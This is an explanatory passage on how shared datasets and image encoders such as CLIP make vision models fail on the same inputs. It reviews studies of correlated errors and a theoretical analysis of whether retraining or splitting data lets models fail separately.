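Many open models now depend on CLIP in several ways, one of which is data filtering. LAION's creators used CLIP to score how well each picture from Common Crawl matched its text, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for their simplified classifier, that filtering with a more robust model makes the next model more robust, but never more robust than the filter. Filtering may also leave the next model with fewer examples of what CLIP misses. If CLIP fails to recognise a polar bear on grass, it will give the picture and its correct caption a low score, so the pair is more likely to be discarded.

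This can't fully explain the CounterAnimal results, because OpenAI's original CLIP was trained on a private collection and had similar failures. But both collections came from the web, where most photographs of polar bears presumably show snow or ice.

Models can also depend on each other more directly, by reusing an encoder. LLaVA-1.5 reads images with CLIP, and PaliGemma reads them with SigLIP. The work on inherited weaknesses found that attacks on the encoder alone can disrupt such models. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for ordinary failures instead. They found pairs of pictures that CLIP's features treat as nearly identical but DINOv2's treat as different, such as the same dog facing left and right, and asked multimodal models about the difference. LLaVA-1.5 answered both questions of a pair correctly 24.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing,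 compared with 95.7% for people. Models built on CLIP mostly did worst on the kinds of difference that CLIP missed most.

In this case, a specific weakness in CLIP seems to carry over to the products built on it. But commercial models of the time also did badly, and their makers had not said which encoders they used. Those models might have had the same weakness because they used a similar encoder, or the questions might have been hard for other reasons.

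Even the attempt to correct ImageNet involved CLIP. Volkov and colleagues showed annotators each picture alongside the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked as most likely, with examples. The annotators could ignore these suggestions, but an object that both the annotator and OpenCLIP missed would have stayed unlabelled.

A few web collections and encoders have taken over much of ImageNet's role for openly available models. It's harder to tell whether the same is true of the leading commercial models, because their developers publish little about their training images. Two companies with secret datasets could both have used the same web pages, and no outsider could measure the overlap.

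### When retraining makes models fail separately

Suppose there is only one dataset and several organisations want models that don't all fail the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far training can help. They define conjunctive error as the event that all of a group of models misclassify the same input. For k models h₁ to h_k and an input x whose correct label is f*(x), it occurs when

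h₁(x) ≠ f*(x), h₂(x) ≠ f*(x), …, and h_k(x) ≠ f*(x)

A single model can fail on an input because its dataset lacked something, or because of chance in training, such as its random starting weights. One model's error rate doesn't show which cause is responsible. Suppose a model gets an input wrong 20% of the time, averaged over all the datasets it might have been trained on and all its possible random starts. In one extreme case, 20% of datasets cause every training run to fail on this input. In the other, every dataset is adequate, but 20% of random starts lead to failure. The table gives the chance that five models all fail.

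| Cause of failure | Five models, same dataset | Five models, separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset that happened to be drawn | 20% | 0.03% |
| Chance in training | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Retraining from a new random start doesn't help if an error comes from the dataset, because all five runs lack the same information. If the error comes from chance in training, each new run has an independent 80% chance of classifying the input correctly.

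Cohen and colleagues illustrate the limit with a rare group. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n pictures contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in 10,000 and a dataset of 10,000 pictures, the probability is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the group is missing, no model trained on that dataset can learn what it looks like, however many models are trained. With five times as many pictures, the chance that the group is missing falls to about 0.7%. Reducing that chance tenfold again takes about 23,000 more pictures each time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this logarithmic growth in the number of pictures needed.

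If five developers each get 10,000 different pictures, there is also a 0.7% chance that none of them gets a picture of the group. But each developer then has a 37% chance of getting none, compared with 0.7% if they pool the pictures. In this example, where a single picture of the group could be enough to learn from, pooling makes the individual models better without making them more likely to all fail together.

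When chance in training is the cause, the paper can guarantee an improvement from retraining on the same data. The guarantee requires a method that is "pointwise replicable": with the random choices held fixed, training on two different samples gives the same answer for any particular input with probability at least 1 − ρ. This sounds like the opposite of variety. But if the answer hardly depends on the sample, it must depend mostly on the random choices, and those can be drawn afresh for each model. If one model errs on the input with probability q (below a half), then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

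chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10%, ρ at 0.01 and five models, the bound is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues advise splitting the data among the models instead, unless there is another reason to want replicability.

The same theory covers shared encoders. Suppose one encoder in ten can't detect some feature, so that every model built on it fails on a certain input, while models built on the other encoders fail on that input 10% of the time. If three models have separately trained encoders, the probability that all three fail is 0.7%. If they share one encoder, it is 10%, and repeating only the fine-tuning can't bring it below that.

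The theory covers tasks with two classes and a fixed correct answer. The worst-case result and the benefits of splitting also assume that some available model makes no errors. Nobody has shown that ordinary training of deep networks is pointwise replicable to a useful degree. Experiments on ImageNet suggest that new random choices help much less than in the favourable case. When Meding and colleagues retrained a network with different starting weights, kappa stayed around 0.7. If two networks have that kappa and are each right 70% of the time, the second correctly classifies only about 21% of the images the first gets wrong.

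Bad luck in sampling can't explain those shared errors either. ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training pictures, and a random sample of that size would contain about 128 members of a one-in-10,000 group. Training on separate samples of the data didn't lower kappa in those experiments. The theory assumes that the training pictures come from the same source as the people or objects a model later classifies, but ImageNet's gaps often arise because the sources differ. If an image search never returns a certain kind of stove, collecting more pictures from that search won't help, and someone has to photograph the stove, as GeoDE's contributors did.
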